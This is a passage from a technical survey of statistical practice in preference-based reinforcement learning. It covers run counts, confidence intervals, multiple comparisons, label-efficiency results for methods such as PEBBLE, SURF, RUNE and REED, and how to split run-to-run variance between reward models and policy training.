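The two terms under the root are 2,666 and 4,690, so the standard error of the difference is 85.8. The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, $\nu$. With $\nu$ at 7.4, the multiplier is 2.34 and the half-width is 200. The 95% interval for the difference is −12 to 389.

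The interval includes zero, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level (the p-value is about 0.06). That does not show that the two conditions are equal, since a true gap of 350 points is as compatible with these ten runs as a gap of 25. If the standard deviations were calculated by dividing by $n$, NumPy's default, rather than $n-1$, the interval widens to about −36 to 413.

Checking whether two methods' confidence intervals overlap can also miss a difference between them. Suppose their mean returns differ by 200 points, with five runs each and standard deviations of 100. Each mean has a 95% t-interval of ±124, so the intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference is 200 ± 146, which excludes zero.

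### How many runs a 100-point gap needs

Researchers can estimate the number of runs before they start. For two methods with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a true gap of $\Delta$, a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap, needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per method. With a standard deviation of 150 and a gap of 100 points, this gives 35.3, or 36 runs. A gap of 50 points would need four times as many.

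With five runs per method, the chance of detecting the 100-point gap is about 15%. An observed gap must exceed about 220 points to be significant, so any significant gap will be more than twice the true one. Five runs per method give 80% power only when the true gap is at least about 300 points, and ten runs when it is at least about 200.

Doing 36 runs with simulated labels takes only computing time. If each run needed 1,400 human labels, people would have to spend more than 110 hours comparing behaviors to test two methods with 36 runs each.

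### What preference-learning papers report

Christiano and colleagues ran each human-label experiment only once, so those results have no standard deviation. If the five simulated-label runs had a standard deviation of 150 and the human-label run had the same spread, the interval for the difference would be ±456 points, and only a larger gap between human and simulated labels could be significant.

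Later papers use more runs but summarise them in different ways. The PEBBLE paper averaged ten runs and plotted standard deviations. In B-Pref, published the same year, Lee and colleagues switched to the interquartile mean (IQM) with 95% confidence intervals. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) reported standard deviations over eight seeds for SARA, an offline method designed to withstand wrong labels, and added a significance test.

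In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use preferences to correct a flawed hand-written reward. They test on simulations such as insulin dosing and motorway traffic rather than the standard control suites. They started with three seeds, then ran six more for every preference-based method in every environment to check that their results were not due to chance variation between seeds. They also switched from the mean to the interquartile mean (IQM) because returns in several settings had long tails or two peaks.

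| Source | Runs per condition | Error bar | Aggregate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 5 with simulated labels, 1 with human labels | None | Mean | None |
| PEBBLE, 2021 | 10 | Standard deviation | Mean | None |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, 2021 | 10 | 95% interval; standard deviation on learning curves | IQM | None |
| Rajaram and colleagues, 2025 | 8 | Standard deviation | Mean | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
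| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2025 | 3, then 9 | Standard error, then 95% bootstrap interval | Mean, then IQM | Overlap of intervals |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | Standard deviation in the table; standard error on learning curves | Mean | None |

The number of runs has not risen steadily since 2017, and the newest study in the table has half as many as PEBBLE. The calculation above shows that even with ten runs, only large differences can be detected reliably when the standard deviation is 150. Most of these papers therefore provide weak support for claims that one method is slightly better than another on a single task.

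Henderson and colleagues recommended significance tests in 2017, but Agarwal and colleagues advised against them, because readers take a non-significant result as proof of no effect and because a large enough sample makes even a trivial effect significant. A confidence interval for the difference between methods largely addresses both concerns, since it shows the plausible sizes of the difference and whether they include zero. Few of the papers in the table provide one.

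### Many comparisons at once

When no real difference exists, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result. Across eight independent tests, the chance of at least one such false positive is 34%. Li and colleagues' main table compares eight kinds of wrong label with a reference kind, at four flip rates on three tasks, which makes 96 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about five would still be significant on average.

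The 822-point average is also the highest of the eight in its column, and a gap picked for being the largest after seeing the results is probably partly luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons the threshold is about 0.006, and the p-value of 0.06 is about ten times that.

The eight comparisons share one set of five reference runs. If those five scored low by chance, every other condition looks better by comparison. Extra reference runs make all eight comparisons more precise, so they are often the best use of spare computing time.

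Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their method significantly beat every baseline in three of four environments "in at least one iteration". Checking several iterations gives each comparison several chances to succeed. But requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level, and is close to a 0.6% test when the intervals are equally wide. Their result is therefore stronger evidence than it sounds, though bootstrap intervals from nine runs may be somewhat too narrow.

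Adding seeds can increase false positives if researchers stop as soon as a result becomes significant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduced that risk by adding the same six seeds throughout. Choosing which seeds to report distorts results more, and Henderson and colleagues noted that some papers reported only their best few runs. With a standard deviation of 150, averaging the best five of ten runs raises the expected mean by about 110 points, more than the 100-point gap that takes 36 unselected runs to detect.

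### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often use the same seeds for every method, as Henderson and colleagues did. They could then compare seed 0 of one method with seed 0 of the other and analyse the differences. The variance of such a difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs. Pairing helps if a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other.

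Pairing five runs of each method reduces the degrees of freedom from eight to four, which can widen the confidence interval. With a standard deviation of 150 and no correlation between paired runs, the interval for the gap between the methods is about ±263 with pairing and ±219 without. Pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.3.

In online preference learning, pairing runs by seed may not make a comparison more precise, because two methods can start from the same weights but soon behave differently and select different clips for labelling. Offline, both methods can train on the same recorded behaviour and the same labels. If each seed also determines which labels are used or which are flipped, both methods get the same easy or hard set, and pairing is more likely to help.

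Using the same seeds doesn't make a small sample more representative. Agarwal and colleagues point out that results from fixed seeds don't show how an algorithm would do with other seeds, and that the fixed seeds may favour some algorithms over others.

### Tasks are a sample too

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but keeps the tasks fixed. Its interval shows how a method's score could vary if someone repeated the experiment on the same tasks, but does not account for variation from the choice of tasks.

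Suppose method A beats method B by 120, 80 and 10 points on three tasks and loses by 50 on a fourth, for an average gain of 40. If there are enough runs to estimate each difference to within 20 points, the interval for the average on these four tasks is about 30 to 50. If the tasks are instead treated as a sample from a wider family, the t-interval is about −80 to 160. A is clearly better on average on this benchmark, but the data give very little evidence about a fifth task. B-Pref also has four tasks, so it has the same limit however many runs it uses.

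Rajaram and colleagues' test shows how much the choice of unit matters. They compared SARA with three baselines on six offline tasks at four flip rates, which gives 24 differences per baseline, one for each pairing of task and flip rate. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, then checks whether the larger ones are mostly positive or mostly negative. It doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. SARA won 16 to 18 of the 24 comparisons against each baseline, with p-values from 0.0011 to 0.0065.

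The test treats the 24 differences as independent, but four of them come from each task, and a method that suits one dataset will tend to do well on it at every flip rate. Averaging the four differences within each task and running the same test on the resulting six values per baseline gives p-values of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.06. SARA still has the higher average on at least five of the six tasks against every baseline, but these p-values are much weaker evidence than 0.0065 that the result would carry over to new tasks.

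Rajaram and colleagues also left two dexterous-hand tasks out of the test, because returns on them varied widely between runs and were similar for all methods. They reported those results separately. Including tasks with such similar returns would probably have weakened the test further.

### When a quarter of the runs fail

Dropping the lowest quarter of scores makes the IQM stable, but in preference learning those scores may be the ones that matter most. An agent that misreads its labels can collapse completely instead of doing slightly worse. Suppose every successful run of a method earns 900 and every failed run earns 100. With 20 runs, the three common summaries respond as follows:

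| Failed runs out of 20 | Mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 | 700 | 900 | 900 |
| 8 | 580 | 660 | 900 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) does not change if up to a quarter of the runs fail. By this measure, a method that reaches 900 in three runs out of four and fails in the other would rank above one that reaches 880 every time. If more than a quarter of the runs fail, the IQM falls quickly, while the median stays at 900 until half have failed.

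Pooling tasks can also hide failures. With four tasks and equal numbers of runs, a method can fail every run on one task without lowering its pooled IQM, since all its failures are in the bottom quarter. B-Pref avoids this by computing the IQM for each task separately. With ten runs, the IQM drops the two lowest and the two highest, so two failed runs could still be left out of the headline figure. The supplement to B-Pref also gives means and standard deviations, which include those runs.

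Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible value. For the method with five failures, the curve drops from 100% to 75% at a return of 100 and stays there until 900, so the failures are easy to see. With only five or ten runs, a plot can show each run as a dot.

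## How return depends on the number of labels

An agent that learns from preferences needs labels, which take people's time, and simulator steps, which take computing time. Researchers call a method feedback-efficient if it reaches a given return with few labels, and sample-efficient if it does so in few steps. A method can use more of one to reduce its need for the other. PEBBLE's exploration phase, for example, uses 10,000 steps to make the first labels more informative.

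Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017 that training an agent on an Atari game took about a day and cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they expected diminishing returns from further savings on labels. On a physical robot, every step takes real time and some steps may be unsafe, so reducing the number of steps matters more. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* addresses this problem with an agent that learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, which greatly reduces the number of real steps it needs.

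The number of labels an agent needs is also linked to the number of simulator steps it needs. Most programs schedule labels by simulator step, so an agent that learns slowly uses its labels on comparisons between clips of clumsy behaviour. A faster learner shows the labeller better behaviour at the same step, so it may need fewer labels.

### Near parity with 700 labels

Christiano and colleagues tested eight robotics tasks: two pendulum-balancing tasks, the Reacher arm, a swimmer, and the Hopper, Walker, Cheetah and Ant robots. They compared training on 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels with training on the true reward, averaging five runs per condition on each task. They also did a single run per task with 700 human labels.

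On all eight tasks, the average performance of agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched that of agents trained on the true reward. Learning from labels tended to be "less stable and higher variance", so training a single agent was riskier with labels than with the true reward. The learning curves show only the average of the five runs, so readers can't see how far apart the runs finished.

Human labels were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, with each worth between half and one simulated label depending on the task. Human labels did better on Ant because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which guided the agent better than the similar bonus in the benchmark's reward. The human runs also differed in ways unrelated to the tasks. One of the paper's authors labelled Reacher and Cheetah, while contractors labelled the rest, and progress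 on Hopper was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. With only one run per task, a labeller who appears half as efficient may just have had an unlucky random seed.

### What the parts of the 2017 method contributed

Christiano and colleagues tested six versions of their method to find out which parts mattered, running each version five times per task with 700 simulated labels. The version that collected every label at the start did poorly because its reward model was never trained on the agent's later behaviour.

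Another version compared single frames instead of 1.5-second clips, and also did much worse. With 15 to 60 steps per clip, a labeller sees 21,000 to 84,000 steps in 700 pairs of clips, but only 1,400 in 700 pairs of frames, so the number of labels is hard to interpret without the clip length.

In a third version, the simulated labeller gave the exact total reward of each segment, and the reward model learned to predict that number. An exact total contains more information than a comparison, which records only which total is larger, yet comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the large variation in the size of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to fit.

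Choosing pairs by disagreement instead of at random gave mixed results and made performance worse on some tasks. The version with a single reward network also had to choose pairs at random, because disagreement is measured between networks. Only a comparison with the random-choice version therefore shows the value of the ensemble, since the full method also chooses pairs differently. The sixth change removed one of the two penalties that keep the reward networks from overfitting.

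### PEBBLE's savings

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and Preference PPO on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, running each condition ten times. They gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 simulated labels and Preference PPO 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO fell short of PPO trained on the true reward.

Part of PEBBLE's advantage came from its exploration phase, which other methods can copy. Preference PPO improved on Quadruped and Walker when Lee and colleagues added the same phase to it. They also tested the effects of PEBBLE's components, but only on Quadruped, the hardest of the three tasks, using 1,400 labels. Recomputing the stored rewards each time the reward model was refit gave a large improvement, and adding the exploration phase then sped up learning and raised the final return.

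Manipulation took many more labels than locomotion. PEBBLE matched SAC on all six Meta-World tasks that Lee and colleagues tried, with budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels on four tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 on Sweep Into and Drawer Open. At four seconds per label, 2,500 labels take nearly three hours and 50,000 take about 56 hours. Clip length explains some of the difference, because the manipulation clips were 10 steps long and the locomotion clips were 50. On Quadruped, the agent also learned more from clips than from single steps.

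Experiments with human labellers used far fewer labels. Lee and colleagues taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 labels, compared with 900 in 2017. In both cases the papers' own authors gave the labels, and the backflip has no true reward for scoring the results. The comparison suggests that Lee and colleagues' method needs fewer labels, but it doesn't establish an 18-fold reduction.

### Which pairs to ask about, and when

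In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested query selection by training PEBBLE on Quadruped with 1,000 and 2,000 labels, ten runs each, under six rules for choosing pairs. The rules were random choice, disagreement, entropy, coverage (which spreads the queries over dissimilar segments) and two hybrids that first picked uncertain pairs and then spread them out.

The two uncertainty rules, disagreement and entropy, gave the highest interquartile means. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. These results apply to a hard task, but in the PEBBLE paper, uncertainty sampling brought no extra gain on Walker or Cheetah. It generally helped on four of the six manipulation tasks and made little difference on the two easier ones. Given these findings and the mixed results of 2017, uncertainty sampling is a reasonable default on hard tasks but not a dependable way to save labels.

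Lee and colleagues also counted ties, using a labeller that declares a tie when two segments have similar rewards. The uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns. A tie can be quite informative when the networks disagree, because a network that gives the first segment a 0.9 chance of being preferred is 0.4 away from the tie's label of 0.5.

A simulated labeller that makes no errors judges close pairs as reliably as lopsided ones, but people are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs. A rule that selects close pairs may therefore save fewer labels with people than in simulation.

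The timing of the labels mattered less. Lee and colleagues compared a uniform schedule with two others that collected the same total number of labels. One doubled the size of the first session to collect more labels early, and the other halved it to collect more later. Over ten runs per condition, neither gave a big gain over the uniform schedule on most tasks. All three schedules collected labels throughout training, so this result doesn't conflict with the failure of collecting every label at the start.

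### Making each label go further

Four methods from 2022 and 2023 build on PEBBLE and try to get more out of the same number of labels. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label extra pairs. It draws unlabelled pairs from the replay buffer and keeps those for which the model predicts the winner with at least 99% confidence (99.9% on some tasks). It then trains the model on these predictions as if a labeller had given them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, confidence of at least 99% means that the two predicted reward sums differ by at least 4.6.

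Such a pseudo-label has little effect on its own, because it differs from the model's prediction by at most 0.01. SURF therefore also crops each 60-step segment to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps and keeps the label. The model may be much less confident about the cropped pair, and training then pushes it to make the same prediction for both versions. If a confident prediction is wrong, this training can reinforce the mistake. On Walker, a looser threshold of 95% lowered performance.

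Park and colleagues ran each condition five times, with 100 or 1,000 labels on three locomotion tasks and 400 to 10,000 on six manipulation tasks. SURF outperformed PEBBLE on every task and matched SAC on four of the manipulation tasks. On Window Open with 400 labels, SURF reached a success rate of about 100%, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE.

The SURF paper also states that PEBBLE needs about six times as many labels on Window Open, since the PEBBLE paper used 2,500. This ratio is less certain than the head-to-head result because 2,500 is the smallest budget the PEBBLE paper lists for the task, and PEBBLE might have managed with fewer. PEBBLE's clips were also only 10 steps long, compared with 60 for SURF, so its 2,500 pairs show 50,000 steps of behaviour and SURF's 400 pairs show 48,000.

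RUNE changes how the agent explores. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for behaviour on which the reward networks disagree:

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t$$

The first term is the average of the three predicted rewards and the second is their standard deviation. If the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the bonus starts at about 0.02 and halves every 700 or 69,000 steps, depending on the decay rate $\rho$. The bonus leads the agent to visit states where the networks disagree, and the next labels can resolve the disagreement.

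Liang and colleagues tested PEBBLE with and without RUNE on six manipulation tasks, and Preference PPO with and without RUNE on a seventh, using two label budgets per task and five runs per condition. The success rate was higher with RUNE in 12 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other two, but the gain never exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.8 ± 0.4 alone and 1 ± 0 with RUNE. Four runs scoring 1 and one scoring 0 would give 0.8 ± 0.4, so a single failed run could account for the whole difference.

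The consistent direction of the results is stronger evidence. If RUNE made no difference, there would be about a 1.6% chance that all seven tasks would lean the same way. But Liang and colleagues reported RUNE's results for the best of three decay rates, a setting that plain PEBBLE does not have, and choosing the best of three raises the score even when the method adds nothing.

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward model partly on how well the critic predicts the preference labels. The program copies the critic, updates the copy once using the current rewards, and uses the copy to predict the labels. It then adjusts the reward model in the direction that would have improved those predictions, and trains the real critic and the policy on the adjusted rewards. It also trains the reward model with the ordinary loss on the labels.

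The critic is an imperfect substitute for the labeller, who judges only the segment. The method uses the critic's estimate at the first step of each segment, which covers everything the current policy would do from there on. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 60% of the weight in that estimate falls on steps after the first 50. The policy's current behaviour can therefore affect what the reward model learns.

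*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) presents REED, a method that also trains the reward network on unlabelled transitions. Part of the network compresses the state and action into a list of numbers from which a simple layer can predict the next state in compressed form. Every stored transition serves as a training example for this prediction without needing a label. The reward is a simple function of the same list, so the model needs the few labels only to learn which outcomes are good.

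REED has two versions. In the distillation version, the network learns to make its prediction match the compressed next state. In the contrastive version, it learns to identify the true next state among others in the batch. The distillation version can collapse, with the network compressing all states to the same representation, so that its predictions are correct but useless. This often happened on Meta-World, where successive observations look much alike.

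### Five methods at equal budgets

Metcalf and colleagues also ran all of these methods on the same tasks and budgets, with ten runs each and an error-free simulated labeller. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the normalised return. An arrow marks a method whose mean differs from PEBBLE's by enough that the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from Welch's formula, excludes zero. The arrow points up if the method did better and down if it did worse.

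| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.47 ± 0.13 ↑ | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.38 ± 0.12 ↑ | 0.66 ± 0.24 ↑ | 0.62 ± 0.22 ↑ |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 0.78 ± 0.12 | 0.76 ± 0.20 | 0.77 ± 0.20 | 0.86 ± 0.20 | 0.90 ± 0.17 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 ± 0.26 | 0.48 ± 0.19 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.83 ± 0.12 ↑ | 0.65 ± 0.16 ↑ | 0.31 ± 0.18 |
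| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.80 ± 0.18 ↑ | 1.10 ± 0.20 ↑ | 1.10 ± 0.21 ↑ | 1.10 ± 0.21 ↑ | 1.10 ± 0.21 ↑ |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 0.55 ± 0.18 ↑ | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.23 ↑ | 0.70 ± 0.28 ↑ |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.14 | 0.56 ± 0.16 ↓ | 0.61 ± 0.17 ↓ | 0.80 ± 0.16 | 0.88 ± 0.22 | 0.94 ± 0.21 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 ± 0.18 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.22 ± 0.10 ↓ | 0.35 ± 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.49 ± 0.25 |
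| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 ± 0.26 | 0.68 ± 0.29 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.59 ± 0.27 | Collapsed | 0.65 ± 0.27 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 ± 0.09 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.22 ± 0.12 | Collapsed | 0.21 ± 0.13 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 ± 0.12 | 0.48 ± 0.26 ↑ | 0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.28 ± 0.25 | Collapsed | 0.47 ± 0.23 ↑ |

If no method differed from PEBBLE, about two of the 46 comparisons would have arrows by chance. Nineteen have arrows, so some of the gains are real. The gains are concentrated in locomotion, on Quadruped and in the tests with 50 labels. On Walker with 500 labels, no method clearly beats PEBBLE. All three arrows on the manipulation tasks are borderline, and rounding or a different way of computing the standard deviation could remove them.

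RUNE's average over the ten rows is 0.46, the same as PEBBLE's, so the consistent lead it had in its own paper did not carry over to a different set of tasks and budgets. However, Metcalf and colleagues kept each method's published settings, and the RUNE paper had tested only manipulation tasks. A method that helps with few labels can also hurt with more. On Cheetah, SURF scores 0.55 with 50 labels, compared with 0.35 for PEBBLE, but 0.56 with 500 labels, compared with 0.86 for PEBBLE.

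The ranking also changes with the task. With 50 labels, Meta-Reward-Net beats both versions of REED on Quadruped but loses to both on Walker and Cheetah. Metcalf and colleagues' abstract gives 83% as REED's result on Quadruped with 50 labels, but their table lists that figure for Meta-Reward-Net.

The main claim made for REED is that it does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. The better version of REED scores 0.66, 0.65 and 0.70 on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah with 50 labels, while PEBBLE scores 0.74, 0.56 and 0.86 with 500. The intervals for these differences extend about 0.2 on each side. The results are therefore compatible with REED matching PEBBLE with a tenth of the labels, but also with it scoring up to 0.28 lower on Walker and 0.37 lower on Cheetah. The comparison also favours REED because the better version was chosen after seeing the results, and the contrastive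 version scored only 0.31 on Quadruped.

Metcalf and colleagues calculate these scores by dividing the agent's return by SAC's at each point in training, then averaging the ratios. Suppose SAC earns 200, 800 and 900 at three checkpoints and a preference-trained agent earns 100, 400 and 900. The agent finishes level with SAC but scores only 0.67, because it got there more slowly. A high score can therefore come from needing fewer training steps as well as from needing fewer labels. The averaging probably helps explain why PEBBLE scores 0.28 on Sweep Into with 10,000 labels here, but had a final success rate of 0.8 with the same number of labels in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

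PEBBLE's own results suggest that its score rises steeply with the number of labels when budgets are small. Going from 50 to 500 labels raises the score by 0.53 on Walker, 0.18 on Quadruped and 0.51 on Cheetah. The effect is weaker at large budgets. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, halving budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 labels lowered PEBBLE's average success rate over six manipulation tasks only from 0.90 to 0.82. A method designed to save labels therefore has much more room to help when labels are few.

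Researchers reduce label budgets in different ways, which affects comparisons of return between budgets. Liang and colleagues stopped asking for labels earlier in training, so the agent's behaviour after that point went unlabelled. The PEBBLE paper kept the same number of feedback sessions but used fewer questions in each.

### Questions about current behaviour

These comparisons are several years old, and much of the later work concerns which clips to compare. A replay buffer contains behaviour that the agent no longer shows. If only the latest 20,000 of a buffer's 200,000 steps resemble the current policy's behaviour, a random pair has a 1% chance of showing that behaviour in both clips. Labels on old clips improve the reward model in situations that the agent no longer visits. QPA (Hu et al., 2024) therefore chooses pairs close to the current policy's behaviour.

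Two clips from the same policy often look alike, which makes them hard to judge. *DAPPER* (2025) therefore trains several policies for a simulated four-legged robot and compares clips across them, favouring pairs that a person should be able to tell apart. This is nearly the opposite of choosing pairs by entropy. An error-free simulated labeller can judge even the close pairs that people find hard, so tests with one can't show which approach would save more of a person's time.

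*PB²* (2025) also uses a population of agents to find more varied behaviour. Its simulated labeller answers at random when two returns are close, so labels on indistinguishable pairs are wasted, as they often are with people. The tests include navigation tasks with only 4 to 20 labels and five runs each, and locomotion tasks from the Control Suite. The baselines include PEBBLE, RUNE and QPA.

*SENIOR* (2025) combines query selection with exploration guided by the learned preferences. The experiments compare it with PEBBLE, Meta-Reward-Net, RUNE and QPA on six Meta-World tasks. SENIOR can run on top of PEBBLE or Meta-Reward-Net, so the experiments can test whether its benefits add to those of an existing label-saving method. The simulated labeller makes no errors. The paper also includes four tasks on a physical robot.

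When several questions are chosen at once, those about the most uncertain pairs may all cover the same thing. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) addresses this by choosing the batch as a whole, using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for finding the set of measurements that together reduce uncertainty the most. Several people can then label the batch at the same time. The method has mathematical guarantees on how quickly it learns, and in experiments it was competitive with training on the true reward while needing few questions.

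PEBBLE is still the standard baseline. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares its method with PEBBLE using 100 labels on Walker and 1,000 on Door Open. The Walker budget is a quarter of the smallest one in the 2021 PEBBLE paper, so a large lead over PEBBLE at 100 labels may be a poor guide to the gap at 1,400, where PEBBLE already matched SAC.

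Some savings also depend on what the researchers count. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) first trained the reward model on data from other tasks, which reduced the labels needed during training on Meta-World by a factor of 20. That is a real saving for someone who already has such data, but anyone else would first have to collect it and would save effort overall only after teaching the robot enough new tasks.

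## Why runs of the same method differ

A preference-trained agent can finish with a low return because its reward model is wrong and it learns the wrong behaviour, or because its policy fails to learn from a sound reward model. Better labels can fix only the first problem, so it's useful to know how much of the spread between runs comes from each.

### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance gives an exact split. Write $G$ for a run's average return and $\hat r$ for the reward model its policy trained on:

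$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid \hat r)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \hat r]\big)$$

The first term, the policy-training variance $\sigma_P^2$, is the variance in return among policies trained on the same reward model, averaged over reward models. The second term, $\sigma_R^2$, is the variance in mean return between reward models.

To measure them, a researcher would repeat the whole labelling and fitting process with several seeds, freeze each finished reward model, and train several new policies on each one, changing only the policy's seed. These are invented results for three reward models:

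| Frozen reward model | Returns of three policies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 930, 900, 870 | 900 | 900 |
| B | 860, 840, 790 | 830 | 1,300 |
| C | 720, 640, 560 | 640 | 6,400 |

The average of the last column, 2,867, estimates the variance from policy training, a standard deviation of 54. The three means have a variance of 18,100, but this includes a third of the policy-training variance because each mean averages three policies. Subtracting 2,867/3 leaves 17,144 for the reward models, a standard deviation of 131. The two variances add up to 20,011, so runs that each pair a new reward model with a new policy have a standard deviation of 141, and reward models account for 86% of the variance.

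Because variances add and standard deviations don't, reducing the smaller source of variation barely lowers the overall standard deviation. In this example, perfectly repeatable policy training would lower it only from 141 to 131, while equally good reward models in every run would lower it to 54.

The split also affects error bars. With $R$ reward models and $P$ policies on each, the standard error of the overall mean is

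$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{RP}}$$

Ten reward models with five policies each give a standard error of 42 in this example. Treating the 50 policies as independent runs would give 20, less than half the correct figure. Training extra policies on the same reward model cannot make up for having few reward models. Three reward models are far too few to estimate $\sigma_R$. If their means are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 70 to 846.

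Readers therefore need to know whether the runs behind an error bar shared a reward model. *MAPL* (2026), a method for robot locomotion, fits each reward model to 500 pairs of trajectories and trains five policies per method with different seeds. If the five policies share a reward model, the spread in their returns reflects only variation from policy training. In the invented example, the standard deviation across such policies would typically be about 54, compared with 141 across complete runs.

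Retraining policies on a frozen reward model takes simulator time but no new labels, so it is attractive when the labels come from people. Christiano and colleagues used single runs with human labels. Training five new policies on the reward model from each run would have shown how much of the result was due to luck in policy training, but not how much it would have changed with another set of human labels.

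The experiment has a limitation for online methods, in which the agent learns from a sequence of reward models. Freezing the last reward model and training new policies on it splits the variance only for those new policies. The original agent's return may depend much less, or much more, on the final reward model. Each final reward model comes with only one original agent, so this approach cannot split the variance among the original agents.

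### Policy training without a reward model

When agents train on the true reward, there is no reward model to add variance, so all of it comes from policy training. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) studied this case with DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from camera images. They trained 40 runs on each of the five Control Suite tasks with the highest relative variance.

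On Walker-walk, the mean return was 769 and the standard deviation was 350. Most runs had similar returns, but a few failed early and never recovered. If 32 of 40 runs scored 950 and eight scored 50, the mean would be 770 and the standard deviation about 365, so such failures could produce nearly all the spread.

Bjorck and colleagues then looked for the cause. For each task they made ten combinations of initial network weights and initial random experience, and started two runs from each combination, keeping all other randomness independent. The correlation between two such runs equals the share of variance that their common starting point explains. The same calculation with two policies per reward model would give 0.86 in the invented example. The measured correlations were close to zero. Ten pairs per task is a small sample, and even averaged over the five tasks the result is compatible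 with a true correlation of roughly 0.3, but it rules out that initial weights mostly determine how well a run does.

The evidence was also against other possible explanations for the variance. Replacing a trained policy's actions with random ones, a few at a time, lowered the return gradually, so the tasks don't require one exact policy. Starting with an image encoder from a successful run only reduced the average standard deviation from 181, for the unmodified agent, to 174.

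The failed runs had a problem in the last step of the policy network, where a tanh function squashes each output into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 0.79 when the output before squashing is 0.5, but only 0.00018 when it is 5, over 4,000 times smaller. The gradient that trains the policy is multiplied by this slope, so a network with very large outputs hardly learns, and it also pushes every joint to its limit. All the Walker runs that Bjorck and colleagues examined began in this state, and most escaped it.

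Bjorck and colleagues tested several changes, running each ten times per task. One was normalisation, which divides the features in the network's last hidden layer by their overall length so that they can't grow without limit.

| Change to the agent | Average return | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (40 runs per task) | 405 | 181 |
| Normalise the policy network | 478 | 84 |
| Normalise the policy network and critic | 568 | 92 |
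| Penalise large outputs before tanh | 468 | 100 |
| Spectral normalisation, which limits the layer's weights | 279 | 105 |
| Raise the learning rate gradually at the start | 384 | 169 |
| Clip large gradients (at 1) | 351 | 188 |
| Normalise both networks, penalise large outputs and train the image encoder on an extra task early on (40 runs per task) | 594 | 82 |

On the finger-turning task, spectral normalisation reduced the standard deviation from 221 to 61, but it also reduced the mean return from 279 to 101. A poor policy can easily have a small spread, but that is of no use. The combined agent more than halved the average standard deviation and raised the return on all five tasks. Walker-walk accounts for about 70% of that reduction, as its standard deviation fell from 350 to 6. On the other four tasks, the average standard deviation fell from 139 to 101.

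With further changes for tasks with rare rewards, the average standard deviation across 21 tasks fell by more than a factor of three. But the combined agent did worse than the original on Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk, whose robots are used heavily in preference papers. Bjorck and colleagues found that a higher learning rate helped on these two tasks.

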